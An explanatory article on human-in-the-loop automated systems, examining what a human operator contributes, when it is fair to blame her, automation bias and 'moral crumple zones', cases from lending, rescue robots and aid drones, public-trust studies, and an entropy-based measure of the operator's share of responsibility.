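# Human-in-the-loop systems and the responsibility of the human operator

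## What a human in the loop is for, and what makes a person responsible

A human-in-the-loop system is an automated system whose output takes effect only after a person decides on it or approves it. The idea comes from engineering, where researchers have studied for decades how operators supervise machines that otherwise run themselves. It has since spread to lending, medicine, welfare and war. Organisations that automate decisions in these fields commonly respond to worries about the software by pointing to the person who checks it.

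In a hypothetical case, a bank's software reads each loan application, calculates a credit score and recommends a loan or a refusal. A clerk has a few minutes for each file, and nothing goes out to the applicant until she approves the recommendation. She approves a refusal based on a mistake, and the applicant loses the flat he was about to buy. The clerk made the last human decision, but she had no part in building the software, cannot see how it weighs the entries on the form, and works to a daily quota that someone else set. What did her approval add? Did it keep humans responsible for the refusal, spread responsibility over several people, or merely shift it to her?

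Such cases involve four roles. The clerk is the operator, who supervises, approves or overrides the system at the moment of use. The designers are the people and firms that built the software. The bank is the deployer, which put the software to use and set the clerk's working conditions. The applicant, who is subject to the decision, is the affected person.

### In, on and out of the loop

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) gives the usual vocabulary. A human in the loop takes an active part in the system's operating cycle, while a human on the loop supervises and steps in only when necessary. A human is out of the loop when the system runs without human input or intervention. The first two are easiest to tell apart by what happens if the person does nothing. If a clerk must approve each refusal, none go out while she is at lunch, but if she only monitors automatic refusals and can stop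 them, they keep going out.

Writers disagree about who counts as in the loop. In *Humans in the Loop*, the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) include anyone involved in a single, particular decision made with an algorithm, which takes in many people whom others would put on the loop. Some writers hold that a clerk who rubber-stamps every score is not in the loop, because her involvement is not meaningful. Crootof and her co-authors deliberately include people like her who achieve nothing, because lawmakers regularly put people into automated processes without making sure that they can do the job.

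Who is in the loop depends on how one describes the task. Crootof and her co-authors use the example of a lift. If the task is to move the cabin to the requested floor, no human has been in the loop since lift attendants disappeared. If the task includes choosing the floor, every passenger is in the loop. At the bank, the loop contains only the clerk if the task is just the final click. If the task is defined more broadly, the loop also includes the engineers who chose the training data and the manager who decided what score is good enough. Crootof and her co-authors call their own narrow definition misleading because it obscures everyone except one person.

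### What the person is there to do

In *Society-in-the-Loop*, Rahwan (2017) gives the human two functions. The first is to spot misbehaviour and correct it. In his example, a credit-scoring system turns down an adult because somebody entered the wrong age, and a person who looks at the applicant's photograph sees the mistake. The second is to be accountable, bearing the consequences if the system does harm and therefore having a reason to keep harm rare. The accountable person can be a drone operator, but Rahwan also includes people who don't operate the system directly, such as a programmer in a development cycle that lasts for years.

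Rahwan also doubts that adding such an operator settles how society should regulate the system. An operator can serve goals that everybody shares, such as landing a plane safely, but a clerk can't decide which notion of fairness a lender's scores should satisfy. Rahwan wants society as a whole to decide questions of that kind.

Crootof and colleagues list nine roles for the human in the loop and do not claim that the list is complete. The first is correction, which includes fixing errors, adjusting a result to fit a particular case and looking for bias against a group. A physician may, for example, adjust a risk estimate that assumes a blood transfusion is available because she knows the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and will refuse one. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS that flagged people for fraud, charged them and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds,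 all without human involvement. A later audit found an error rate of 93 percent, compared with 44 percent in cases where a human reviewer had taken part. The reviewers seem to have caught many of the errors, although the two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, and an error rate of 44 percent is still high.

A person can also justify a decision. An applicant who is refused wants a reason so that he can accept the refusal or contest it, and many algorithms cannot give one that would satisfy him. Crootof and colleagues cite a study in which people found a legal decision less legitimate the more AI had been involved in it, though it mattered far more to them whether someone had gathered the data for that particular decision. But if a clerk does not understand an algorithm's score, the reason she gives the applicant is one she made up afterwards.

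In the strong form of the argument from dignity, a human decision is more humane simply because a human made it, whereas an automated one reduces the applicant to his data. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, offers a political version, in which the rule of law requires anyone who dispenses justice to be someone to whom the same law could apply. A loan clerk, for example, may need a loan herself one day. In the weak form, the clerk's humanity matters less than how she uses it, such as by listening to the applicant or taking his circumstances into account. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, criticises writing on human oversight for usually focusing on the professional who uses the system, and argues that the central question should include whether the person subject to the decision still has room to understand and question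 it.

The remaining roles are more mixed. A pilot provides resilience by taking over when the autopilot fails. The clerk can serve as an interface between the bank's system and the applicant, who may have no one else at the bank to telephone. Some people are in the loop to create friction, slowing a process whose speed is dangerous, as when a regulator requires human approval for individual high-speed trades. Others are "warm bodies", there to keep their jobs, or stand-ins, there to show that something has been done about the risks of automation. Crootof and colleagues suspect that there are a great many stand-ins.

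These roles can conflict. An operator who is there to add friction needs to work slowly, which would be dangerous when taking over from a failing autopilot. More importantly, an organisation can hire a person for one role and judge her by another. If the bank keeps the clerk mainly so that applicants have someone to talk to, she gets little chance to become good at finding errors, but the bank will still be tempted to ask her why she missed an error.

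### Four senses of "responsible"

Whether the clerk should have to answer for the refusal depends on what "responsible" means. Causal responsibility is the extent to which a person's contribution shaped the outcome. The clerk's click helped cause the refusal, as did the wrong entry and the software. Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a post, and hers may be to read every file before she approves it. Moral responsibility means that it is appropriate to praise or blame a person for an outcome. Liability is the legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty, and it may fall on the bank even if nobody there did anything blameworthy.

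A person can have any of these kinds of responsibility without the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes a person who flips a switch and causes an explosion that she had no reason to expect. She caused it, but it doesn't follow that she deserves blame. The encyclopedia's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) cites a case from the computer ethicist Donald Gotterbarn that separates moral duty from legal duty. A programmer wrote code to move an X-ray device up and down a pole and never considered that a patient might be underneath. A technician later lowered the device to table height and crushed a patient. Gotterbarn holds that programmers have a moral responsibility to consider such risks whether or not the law requires it.

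After an accident, people easily move from one sense of "responsible" to another. They find the last person who touched the controls, look up her duties in the job description, and conclude that she is to blame, but each of these steps needs its own argument.

### Four conditions for fair blame

Philosophers have traditionally blamed a person for an act only if it was up to her and she knew what she was doing. These requirements are called the control condition and the knowledge, or epistemic, condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* finds both in Aristotle, who held that an act deserves praise or blame only if it originates in the agent, without outside compulsion, and the agent is aware of what she is doing or bringing about. The encyclopedia's entry on computing lists three similar conditions: a causal connection to the outcome, knowledge of the possible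 consequences, and freedom to choose.

For an operator at a screen, control takes more than a button. She needs the authority to reject the output, enough time to use that authority, and enough freedom from pressure that rejecting it is a real option. Knowledge carries over as it stands. So it is fair to blame an operator for an outcome if she had all of the following:

- knowledge: she understood what the system does and how it tends to fail, and she could see the relevant facts of the case in front of her;
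- power: she had the authority to decide otherwise and a working means of doing so;
- time: she had long enough to look into the case and to act before the output took effect;
- independence: she could form her own view and follow it without fear of punishment or heavy pressure to side with the machine.

These four conditions are the test for every case below, from aid drones to military targeting. Crootof and colleagues similarly suggest that a human with the "power, information, judgment, and time" to make the final decision might legitimately bear responsibility for it. Judgment is a quality of the person, but independence also depends on her surroundings. A clerk with excellent judgment is not free to use it if her manager penalises every override.

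A naval accident that Crootof and colleagues describe shows how the knowledge condition can fail. In 2017 the American destroyer USS *John McCain* collided with another vessel, and ten sailors died. The ship's new navigation system had been prone to errors, so the captain ran it in manual mode. He did not know that this removed safeguards and let helmsmen transfer steering between stations without realising it. The Navy found him at fault and charged him with homicide.

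An official at a counter more often lacks power. In several countries, managers and computer experts have turned the rules on student loans, benefits and taxes into software, and the officials who meet citizens can do little to question or change a decision. The political scientists Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis concluded that responsibility had moved from "street-level" to "system-level" bureaucrats, according to the encyclopedia's entry on computing. If our clerk can only click "approve" or send the file to a supervisor who always approves it, she is in much the same position.

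The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* leaves open whether a person must actually be aware of doing wrong to be blamed, or only capable of that awareness. Requiring actual awareness would excuse a clerk who never opens the files. But Aristotle held that a person can be responsible for carelessness that comes from her own earlier choices. By the same reasoning, an operator can plead ignorance if her employer never offered training, but not if she skipped it.

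In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt challenged the power condition with a well-known example. A man, Jones, decides on an action for his own reasons, while another man, Black, stands ready to make him do it if he shows any sign of wavering. Jones does not waver. He could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible. A clerk who turns an applicant down out of spite, when the bank would have reversed any other decision, resembles Jones, and most people would blame her for something. Philosophers still argue over whether Frankfurt's example works, but it does not address the more common situation, in which the operator goes along with the output because she has no real way to do anything else.

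### Why the person at the screen may not check

An operator can formally meet all four conditions and still let errors through. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The Stanford entry on computing uses the term more broadly, for relying on automation either too much or too little. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after mistaking it for an attacking military aircraft, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, an advanced tracking and targeting system. Two nearby warships had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but their captains didn't dispute the *Vincennes*' identification because they assumed that its equipment gave its crew information they lacked.

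Too little trust in a machine can be as dangerous as too much. An operator of the Therac-25, a radiation machine of the 1980s, had grown used to frequent, cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. She tended to ignore them, so she did not notice when the machine was about to overdose a patient.

Giving the operator the final decision does not solve the problem. Research that Ji reviews has found overreliance, complacency and weaker judgment even among operators who keep formal authority. It is harder to say whether the bias excuses an operator, since it is only a tendency and a trained person can sometimes resist it. But a deployer who knows about the bias and still sets a quota that leaves operators no time to question the system's output has needlessly made errors more likely.

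The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that the difficulty lies in the job itself, because automation takes over the routine work and leaves a person to monitor the machine, which is the task people do worst, and to step in when it fails. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, cites Bainbridge alongside later research on pilots and other operators. Pilots' awareness generally falls as automation increases, and skills fade when a machine does the work. The person therefore meets the rare emergency with less attention and less practice than someone who had been doing the job by hand.

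Policymakers tend to make a mistake that Crootof and colleagues call the "MABA-MABA trap", after an old habit of listing what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". A regulator notices that an algorithm handles unusual circumstances badly, remembers that people handle them well, and adds a person, assuming the combination will have the strengths of both. But by then the person's job has changed, for example from assessing applicants to watching an algorithm's scores.

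### Responsibility gaps and moral crumple zones

If an operator does not meet the four conditions, somebody else may, or perhaps nobody does. A responsibility gap is a harm for which nobody meets the usual conditions of blame. The term goes back to the philosopher Andreas Matthias. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, he argued in 2004 that the less people can control or intervene in what complex computer systems do, the less we can reasonably hold them responsible for it. A responsibility gap differs from the problem of "many hands", where several people may well be at fault, but so many contributed to the harm that it is difficult to say who was responsible for what.

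Putting a human in the loop supplies an identifiable person, but this closes the responsibility gap only if she meets the conditions for responsibility. A more demanding proposal, meaningful human control, tries to specify how much influence and awareness she should have. If she doesn't meet the conditions, people may blame her anyway, and Elish calls her position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, the nearest human operator, who had limited control over the system, absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

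One of Elish's two main examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another reading, which was misleading. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe and had kept the reactor running, but two weeks after the accident the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it primarily on "human error" in a headline.

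The other is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the junior pilots pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. The stall became so extreme that the computer rejected the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning resumed. American news reports focused on the pilots' loss of "cognitive control". Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on this plane.

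Three Mile Island is the stronger of the two cases, because the operators there lacked the information they needed. Elish grants that the Air France pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover from a stall at high altitude, so blaming them seems fairer. She defends them by arguing that years of automated flying had eroded their skills and that the cockpit's design discouraged the correct move. Without Bainbridge's argument, the objection that they should have known what to do would be hard to answer.

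Elish uses the Therac-25 to show that operators do not always become crumple zones. The machine massively overdosed six patients, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could tell that something had gone wrong only when patients reported pain, and the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. People seem to blame operators most readily when an accident is sudden and public and nobody yet knows the cause. This conclusion is based on a handful of well-known accidents, mostly as American media covered them, so it does not show how often the pattern occurs.

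### How much of the responsibility is the operator's?

On one view, the operator is responsible because she makes the decision. Software can steer a choice without making it, and the clerk who clicks "approve" adopts the recommendation as her own. The practical case for this view is at least as strong. Nobody can punish an algorithm, as Rahwan observes, so a person must face consequences if it does harm, and one person with the final say has more reason to take care than many contributors who can each blame another. Aviation already works this way. American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority over its operation, and the courts have consistently upheld that rule. Someone who holds this view need not be harsh on overworked clerks. If the quota leaves the clerk no time to check, the bank should change it so that her final say is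 real, and then hold her responsible for her decisions.

Others think that the operator mostly just receives the blame. Their best argument is about how organisations define failure. Elish explains that an autopilot's certification counts it as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. No certificate covers the handover itself, so if the handover fails, the pilot is the only component that can be said to have malfunctioned. The aftermath of the *McCain* collision fits this account. According to Crootof and colleagues, nobody who developed or deployed the navigation system had faced any known consequences, and the Navy went on to commit nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of it. They also cite the scholar Ben Green, who argues that rules requiring human oversight often make faulty government algorithms look legitimate. If he is right,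 the clerk's approval exposes her to unfair blame and also helps the bank keep a bad model.

Holding the operator responsible need not reduce anyone else's responsibility, although both views tend to treat responsibility as a fixed sum to be divided. Whether the bank deserves blame depends on what it knew and could have done, and the clerk's carelessness does not change those facts. She can be fully to blame for not reading the file while the bank is fully to blame for a quota that discouraged reading. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum distinguishes liability, which is a matter of finding someone to pay and may let others off once that person is found, from accountability, which applies to everyone involved. Compensation is a fixed sum, since the applicant should recover his loss only once, and this may be part of why people expect blame to be one too.

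A serious objection is that if moral responsibility depends partly on how much a person did to cause an outcome, adding contributors may reduce each one's causal share, and so their blame. The philosopher Christopher Kutz argues against this reasoning using the Allied bombing of Dresden. Far more bombers flew than were needed to destroy the city, so each pilot could plausibly say that his own bombs made no difference. Kutz would still hold the pilots accountable because they took part with overlapping intentions. It is not obvious how far his answer extends to a designer, a bank manager and a clerk who share the aim of processing loans but have no common aim of harming anyone.

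## What the human adds in aid drones, rescue robots and automated care plans

Disaster rescue is probably the most favourable setting for a human in the loop. Rescue robots are ground vehicles, drones and boats that let rescuers see and act in places too dangerous or cramped for a person. Their first reported use was in 2001 at the ruins of the World Trade Center in New York, where the Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue (CRASAR), a research group, directed the work. The robots, some small enough to fit in a backpack, crawled into gaps too narrow for a rescuer and through areas on fire or without breathable air.

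Operators had to steer all of these robots by remote control, because none of the software that researchers had shown at competitions worked on a machine tough enough for real rubble. The operators therefore contributed far more than the loan clerk, who only approves or rejects the software's output. Depending on an operator also had a drawback. One robot never came out of the rubble because it lost its radio link and had no software that could move it back into range.

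Later robots do more of the steering themselves, but rescuers still want a person involved. *The future of rescue robotics* (Nosengo, 2019) describes a review for which researchers at NCCR Robotics, a Swiss research network, interviewed seven rescue experts from the United States, Japan and three European countries. The experts saw robots as support rather than replacements, and they wanted to keep a human in the loop because priorities can change quickly during a rescue. Their reason is a good one, even though the sample is small and rescuers have an interest in keeping their jobs. A robot may be halfway through searching the upper floors when a neighbour reports that a family sleeps in the basement, and someone has to decide whether to turn it round.

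### Talking to a trapped person

In the two years after the World Trade Center search, CRASAR equipped its robots with two-way audio, medical sensors, a way to deliver fluids and a link to remote medical specialists. If such a robot reaches a woman under a collapsed staircase, a rescuer can use it to ask where she is hurt and whether anyone else is nearby, and she can ask how long she will have to wait. Before giving her fluids or shifting the debris beside her, the rescuers can explain what they want to do, and she can agree or refuse.

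Her answers may also correct the rescuers' mistakes. A robot's cameras often sit only a few inches above the ground in a cramped, cluttered space, and at the World Trade Center the searchers missed several sets of victims' remains because the images were so hard to interpret. The woman may know something the cameras don't show, for example that the slab her rescuers plan to lift is holding up the beam above her.

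The conversation can comfort her too. Harbers and colleagues (2017), who held workshops on the ethics of rescue robots, point out that a wounded person in a collapsed building may be shocked to be suddenly face to face with a robot, especially if no humans are around. A voice that explains what the robot is and who sent it should make this less frightening.

Speech software can now ask where it hurts, explain a procedure and wait for a yes, so a machine could hold much of this conversation by itself. But somebody also has to be able to act on her answer. If she says that the slab must stay where it is, a rescuer can tell the crew to stop, which a robot that only records her reply cannot do. The rescuer can also promise that people are coming and help to keep that promise.

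People seem to want the same flexibility in less dramatic settings. *A cold, technical decision-maker* (Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues, 2020) describes five workshops, held in late 2019, in which 60 people in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States discussed software that diagnosed strokes, screened job applicants, scored borrowers or helped the police. The participants thought AI was good at mechanical tasks but bound to rigid criteria. They felt it lacked "negotiability", the paper's term for the ability to go beyond the formal criteria and work flexibly around the system. Since then, software has become much better at understanding unusual explanations. But negotiability also requires the authority to make an exception, which an organisation can withhold from a clerk as easily as from a program.

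Talking to a victim through a robot is still worse than being there. Harbers and colleagues warn that working this way can make it harder for medical staff to advise victims or judge who needs help first. A medic beside the trapped woman could take her pulse and see how pale she is. But nobody can reach her yet, so the realistic alternative is a silent robot.

### Does a human in the loop reassure people?

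Most people who depend on an automated system never speak to its operator. At most they know that there is one, and organisations hope that this will reassure them. Naomi Aoki of the University of Tokyo tested whether it does in an online experiment on nursing care plans, published in 2021 as *The importance of the assurance that "humans are still in the decision loop"*. A nursing care plan sets out the help that an older or ill person will receive, and software can draft one from data it collects about the person's needs. Aoki found that people trusted AI more in this role when they were assured that humans were still in the decision loop.

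Their trust rose because they were told how the decision would be made. It would have risen just as much if the humans had then approved every plan without reading it.

In workshops on AI for Parkinson's disease, several participants said that human oversight added reassurance and accountability, according to *Stakeholder Perspectives on Trustworthy AI for Parkinson Disease Management*. A participant in *Cautious optimism*, which collects public views on medical AI, wanted a human always in the loop in healthcare, for accountability and because a person understands the context. The same participant would let software run by itself when less was at stake, as long as someone could step in after an error.

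Whether a human in the loop raises trust also depends on the alternative. In *Patient Perceptions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey about AI-written summaries of clinical trials, patients trusted AI working without people the least and people working without AI the most. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* describes an experiment in which Chen and Cui gave 1,762 American adults different accounts of the same physician. Participants trusted the physician less, and were less willing to seek care, if the account mentioned AI use. Trust was lowest if the account said the physician used AI "extensively".

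A physician who uses AI is a human in the loop. So people may trust a system more when a person joins it, but trust a person less when she starts using the system, even though both changes lead to the same arrangement. Aoki's result is a poor guide to how clients will react if a care planner who used to write their plans herself starts approving a program's drafts, because they will compare the new arrangement with how she worked before rather than with a machine working alone.

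Several researchers have looked for a reassuring effect of human oversight and not found one. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, 267 participants judged loan decisions that came with or without an explanation, human oversight and a way to contest the result. Explanations improved participants' sense that the lender had informed them fairly, and a way to contest the decision improved their sense that the procedure was fair. Human oversight had no detectable effect on either. This doesn't prove that oversight has no effect, but the experiment was sensitive enough to detect the other two effects.

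*Balancing automation and discretion* reports a smaller test with a self-service kiosk. Forty-three participants used it to renew an identity card and apply for social housing. The kiosk seemed to run on AI, but in "Wizard-of-Oz" studies like this one, a hidden person typically operates the machine. For some participants the AI decided alone, for others a human supervised it, and for the rest a human decided with the AI's advice. The measurements showed no significant differences between the groups, but with so few people, only a large difference would have been detectable. In interviews afterwards, participants said they valued human involvement if the oversight was meaningful and not just symbolic.

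Other results suggest that human involvement reassures people. *Legit or Not?* (Sanchez Velez, 2025), a master's-level experiment at Leiden University with 164 participants, found that Dutch citizens considered automated decisions by local government less legitimate if no human oversaw them. *In AI We Trust?* (2019) found that people trusted an AI's decision more if humans had trained the AI. When a human made the decision, how the AI had learned didn't matter to them. A person somewhere in the process was apparently enough to reassure them, even one who would never see the case. One participant, however, objected that the scientists could train the AI to be entirely unfair and that outsiders would have no way to tell.

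The loan experiment may explain the mixed results. An applicant can use the chance to contest a refusal, but she may not benefit from a supervisor she will never meet. The woman trapped in the rubble has both human oversight and a chance to contest the decision, because she can argue with the person who makes it. Some laws are meant to give people a similar opportunity by entitling them to put their case to a human.

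### Is the trust deserved?

The number of changes a human reviewer makes is little evidence of how well she works unless one also knows how many errors there were and whether she changed the right things. Suppose a care planner reviews 1,000 plans drafted by software and changes ten. If those ten were the only faulty plans, she has done her job perfectly, even though her clients might conclude that she hardly checks anything. If 100 were faulty, she has let at least 90 through.

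In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people online to make a prediction with a recommendation from either an algorithm or another participant. Some had to hand over the prediction completely, while others could adjust the recommendation. People chose the algorithm over an equally accurate human 66 percent of the time, and this preference rose by seven percentage points if they could monitor and adjust the result. But they were less likely to intervene when the recommendations were least accurate. Sele and Chugunova conclude that putting a human in the loop made people more willing to use the algorithm and made the decisions less accurate.

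The participants in that experiment were members of the public, and a trained planner might do better. But the tendency to go along with a poor system appears elsewhere too. Yin and colleagues ran three experiments with a total of 3,793 people. In the first, participants agreed with an AI system about 82 percent of the time when it was 95 percent accurate, and about 75 percent of the time when it was only 60 percent accurate. Agreement isn't always deference, since people may have reached the same answer by themselves, but how often they agreed depended surprisingly little on how accurate the system was.

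Human oversight had better results in child protection. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in which staff used an algorithm to help decide which families to investigate. Their decisions were more efficient and more equitable than those of staff working without it. Human oversight also reduced disparities in investigations by race, ethnicity, gender and socioeconomic status, compared with an estimate of what would have happened if the algorithm had decided alone. It seemed to reduce disparities in children's health too, but those differences were not statistically significant. Because the algorithm-only results are estimates, they are less certain than a direct comparison would be. They still suggest that professionals making real decisions can correct a system in ways that matter, as the human reviewers in Michigan's unemployment agency seem to have done.

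Whether the care planner deserves people's trust depends partly on what they trust her to do. If she changes few plans but visits each client, explains the plan and listens to objections, she has earned their trust as someone to talk to, but not necessarily as a reliable check on errors. If an agency tells clients "a person checks every plan" but gives her two minutes for each, it has promised something she cannot deliver. The promise also makes her the obvious person to blame when a faulty plan harms someone, even though she lacked the time to find the fault.

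### Inspecting a detention centre by drone

Aid organisations use drones to map disaster areas and to carry vaccines and blood to remote places. In *Drones in Humanitarian Contexts, Robot Ethics, and the Human–Robot Interaction*, van Wynsberghe and Comes (2020) imagine an aid organisation that wants to inspect a centre where immigration authorities hold migrants, many of whom have fled persecution. It sends a drone instead of a worker, and a human operates the drone from a distance. This saves time and money and keeps workers out of danger.

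A human already controls the drone, but van Wynsberghe and Comes find five problems with this arrangement. They take no position on human-in-the-loop design in general, and they don't discuss the effect of adding a microphone and loudspeaker. But each of their concerns can be used to test how much talking with the operator would help.

A major concern about aid drones is the loss of context. Aid workers who visit a detention centre hear reports of abuse and torture and judge how the detainees are coping. A drone would probably record the number of rooms and occupants and any fighting, but miss illness and trauma. An operator with two-way audio could ask about these. But the International Committee of the Red Cross, which carries out such visits, interviews detainees in private, and a detainee who has to shout up at a drone can't safely complain about a guard standing nearby.

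A visit also lets workers do small kindnesses, such as sharing a cup of coffee. Van Wynsberghe and Comes retell a Red Cross worker's story in which a few drops of perfume, given as a gift, restored detainees' feeling of dignity. An operator speaking through a loudspeaker could be friendly and let detainees know that someone outside cares what happens to them, which has some value but offers much less human contact than a visit.

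Aid workers learn to recognise people's needs by being among them, as doctors learn from their patients, and they may never develop this skill if drones take over the visits. Bainbridge made a similar argument about operators who monitor machines instead of doing the work. Talking through a drone would give an operator practice in asking questions, but not in noticing the smell of a cell or the way a detainee looks at a guard. Van Wynsberghe and Comes think training could reduce the problem. They also suggest sending the drone with the worker, to survey the grounds and help protect her while she talks to people inside.

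Two-way communication would help most with informational transparency. People under a drone can't tell whether it belongs to an aid organisation, a hostile government or a private company, or whether it is inspecting the building or tracking them. An operator could introduce herself, explain the flight and answer questions. The detainees would still have to trust her, since a hostile government could broadcast the same message. Advance notice from somebody they already trust would probably help more.

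The last concern is stress, which researchers had barely studied in people beneath aid drones. Van Wynsberghe and Comes cite research in which heart monitors on American black bears showed a stress response to drone flights even when the bears didn't run away. This doesn't prove that drones stress detainees, but it suggests that calm behaviour can be misleading. An operator who asks people below whether the drone bothers them might not learn how it affects them, and hearing a voice from the drone could add to their stress. Van Wynsberghe and Comes want proper studies before organisations fly drones over people in this way, but they also fear that companies will test drones on vulnerable communities mainly for the benefit of richer countries.

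Two-way audio is much more valuable in the rubble than at the detention centre, because no rescuer could have reached the rubble. A worker could have visited the detention centre, and talking through the drone makes up for only part of what the detainees lose when nobody comes in person. That loss comes from the organisation's decision to send a drone, which the operator may have had no part in. If the inspection misses abuse inside the cells, it would be unfair to blame the operator, because however carefully she flew, she could know only what the camera showed her.

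### Who answers for a rescue robot?

*Ethical Concerns in Rescue Robotics* (Battistuzzi, Recchiuto and Sgorbissa, 2021) reviews peer-reviewed papers on the ethics of rescue robots. Only six of the 429 entries found in the search qualified. They raise seven concerns: fairness and discrimination, false or excessive expectations, the replacement of workers, privacy, responsibility, safety, and trust. Most of the papers rely on imagined scenarios or simulations, so the list is better evidence of researchers' worries than of actual problems at disaster sites.

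An operator can help with several of these concerns. She can stop a robot that is about to hit someone, and if she knows its limits, she can refuse to send it on a task it can't do. She may also make the robot easier to trust. Stormont, who wrote one of the six papers, argues that people lack confidence in autonomous robots because they can't predict them, while members of a rescue crew can usually predict one another, especially if they have trained together. But an operator may reduce victims' privacy, since she is one more person who sees their injuries and the inside of their homes.

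Unfairness can be hard for an operator to notice. Brandão and colleagues imagine a drone that searches for victims and delivers medicine from a base in the city centre. Many students live near the base, so the drone finds many young people but reaches older people elsewhere later, although they are less likely to survive the wait. An operator who approves each flight might see only a sensible route and a rising count of people found. The planners who chose where to put the base and how to count victims are better placed to see the problem.

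Harbers and colleagues provide the best argument for keeping an operator. They observe that when a robot acts without human supervision and causes harm, it can be unclear whether the operator, the software developer, the manufacturer or even the robot itself is responsible. Responsibility is even harder to assign if the robot learns from experience or makes choices that nobody explicitly programmed. If an operator is in charge of each important step, investigators at least know whom to ask, and the operator has a reason to be careful.

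Whether the operator deserves blame still depends on the four conditions. An operator who steers a robot herself clearly has power over it, usually more than someone who approves a recommendation. Her knowledge is less reliable, because she sees the site through the robot's cameras, and she may have very little time. Her employer can make both problems worse. CRASAR found strong evidence that one robot needs two people, one to drive it and the other to look for signs of survivors. If an agency saves money by giving both jobs to one operator and she drives past a victim, much of the fault lies with the agency.

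Carlsen and colleagues, in another paper that Battistuzzi and her co-authors reviewed, report that rescuers may worry about a robot's recordings because they let other people scrutinize a rescue. Someone replaying the footage in an office can pause on a shape that the operator had two seconds to notice. Many legal systems already make allowance for decisions under such pressure by protecting rescuers from liability if they act reasonably and in good faith. The footage can also help the operator if it shows that the victim was never visible on her screen.

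## Laboratory measures of the operator's share in the outcome

Causal responsibility looks easier to measure than moral responsibility, since it concerns only how much a person contributed to the outcome. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a formula for it, intended to help designers estimate how much an operator will actually contribute to a system. The operator's score ranges from 0, if the system's output fully determines the operator's actions, to 1, if the output has no effect on them.

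Douer and Meyer's formula depends on how well an outsider could predict the operator's decisions from the system's output alone. Suppose a bank's software flags some loan applications for refusal. If the clerk refuses exactly the flagged applications, anyone who can see the flags knows what she will do. If she often departs from the flags, her decisions are harder to predict from them, and the formula attributes the remaining unpredictability to her.

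### Calculating the share

Douer and Meyer measure unpredictability with entropy, a quantity from information theory. Entropy is the average uncertainty about a result before one learns it, and its unit is the bit. The toss of a fair coin has an entropy of one bit, the highest possible for a yes/no result. If a clerk refuses only one applicant in a hundred, someone who always guesses "approved" will nearly always be right, and the entropy of her decisions is about 0.08 bits. If she approves everyone, it is zero. In general, if she says yes with probability p, the entropy is:

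H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Let X be the operator's choice and Y the system's classification. H(X) is the uncertainty about her choice for someone who knows only how often she says yes. H(X|Y), the conditional entropy, is the average uncertainty that remains when that person can also see the system's classification. Her share is the remaining uncertainty divided by the original uncertainty:

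Resp(X) = H(X|Y) / H(X) = [H(X,Y) − H(Y)] / H(X)

H(X,Y) is the combined uncertainty about the operator's choice and the system's classification. Subtracting H(Y), the uncertainty about the classification, leaves the part that comes from the operator.

Suppose the bank's software flags 20 percent of applications. A compliant clerk confirms 95 percent of the flags and refuses 2 percent of the unflagged applications. A sceptical clerk confirms 70 percent of the flags and refuses 10 percent of the unflagged applications.

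| Step | Compliant clerk | Sceptical clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of her choice if the software flags the file | 0.286 | 0.881 |
| Entropy of her choice if it does not | 0.141 | 0.469 |
| Average remaining uncertainty | 0.2 × 0.286 + 0.8 × 0.141 = 0.170 | 0.2 × 0.881 + 0.8 × 0.469 = 0.551 |
| Overall refusal rate | 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.206 | 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.220 |
| Original uncertainty, from that rate | 0.734 | 0.760 |
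| Her share | 0.170 / 0.734 = 0.23 | 0.551 / 0.760 = 0.73 |

The clerk's share differs from the percentage of cases in which she overrules the software. In 1,000 files, the compliant clerk approves 10 flagged applicants and refuses 16 unflagged ones, so she overrules the software in 2.6 percent of cases. Her share is much higher than that because most of her decisions are predictable approvals, and a few surprises account for much of the uncertainty. The sceptical clerk overrules the software 140 times. The calculation does not show whether either clerk was right to overrule the software.

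The full model also covers machines that gather information, analyse it and carry out actions. The numerator is then the uncertainty that remains about the final action given all of the machine's measurements, conclusions and choices.

### How good the operator is compared with the system

Douer and Meyer predict the operator's share in the outcome before anyone uses the system by working out what a perfectly rational operator would do. They treat the operator and the system as two detectors, each trying to tell a "signal", such as a defective part, from "noise", such as an intact one. A detector's sensitivity is its ability to tell them apart. Its threshold is how much evidence it needs to report a signal, and the best threshold depends on how common signals are and how serious each kind of mistake is.

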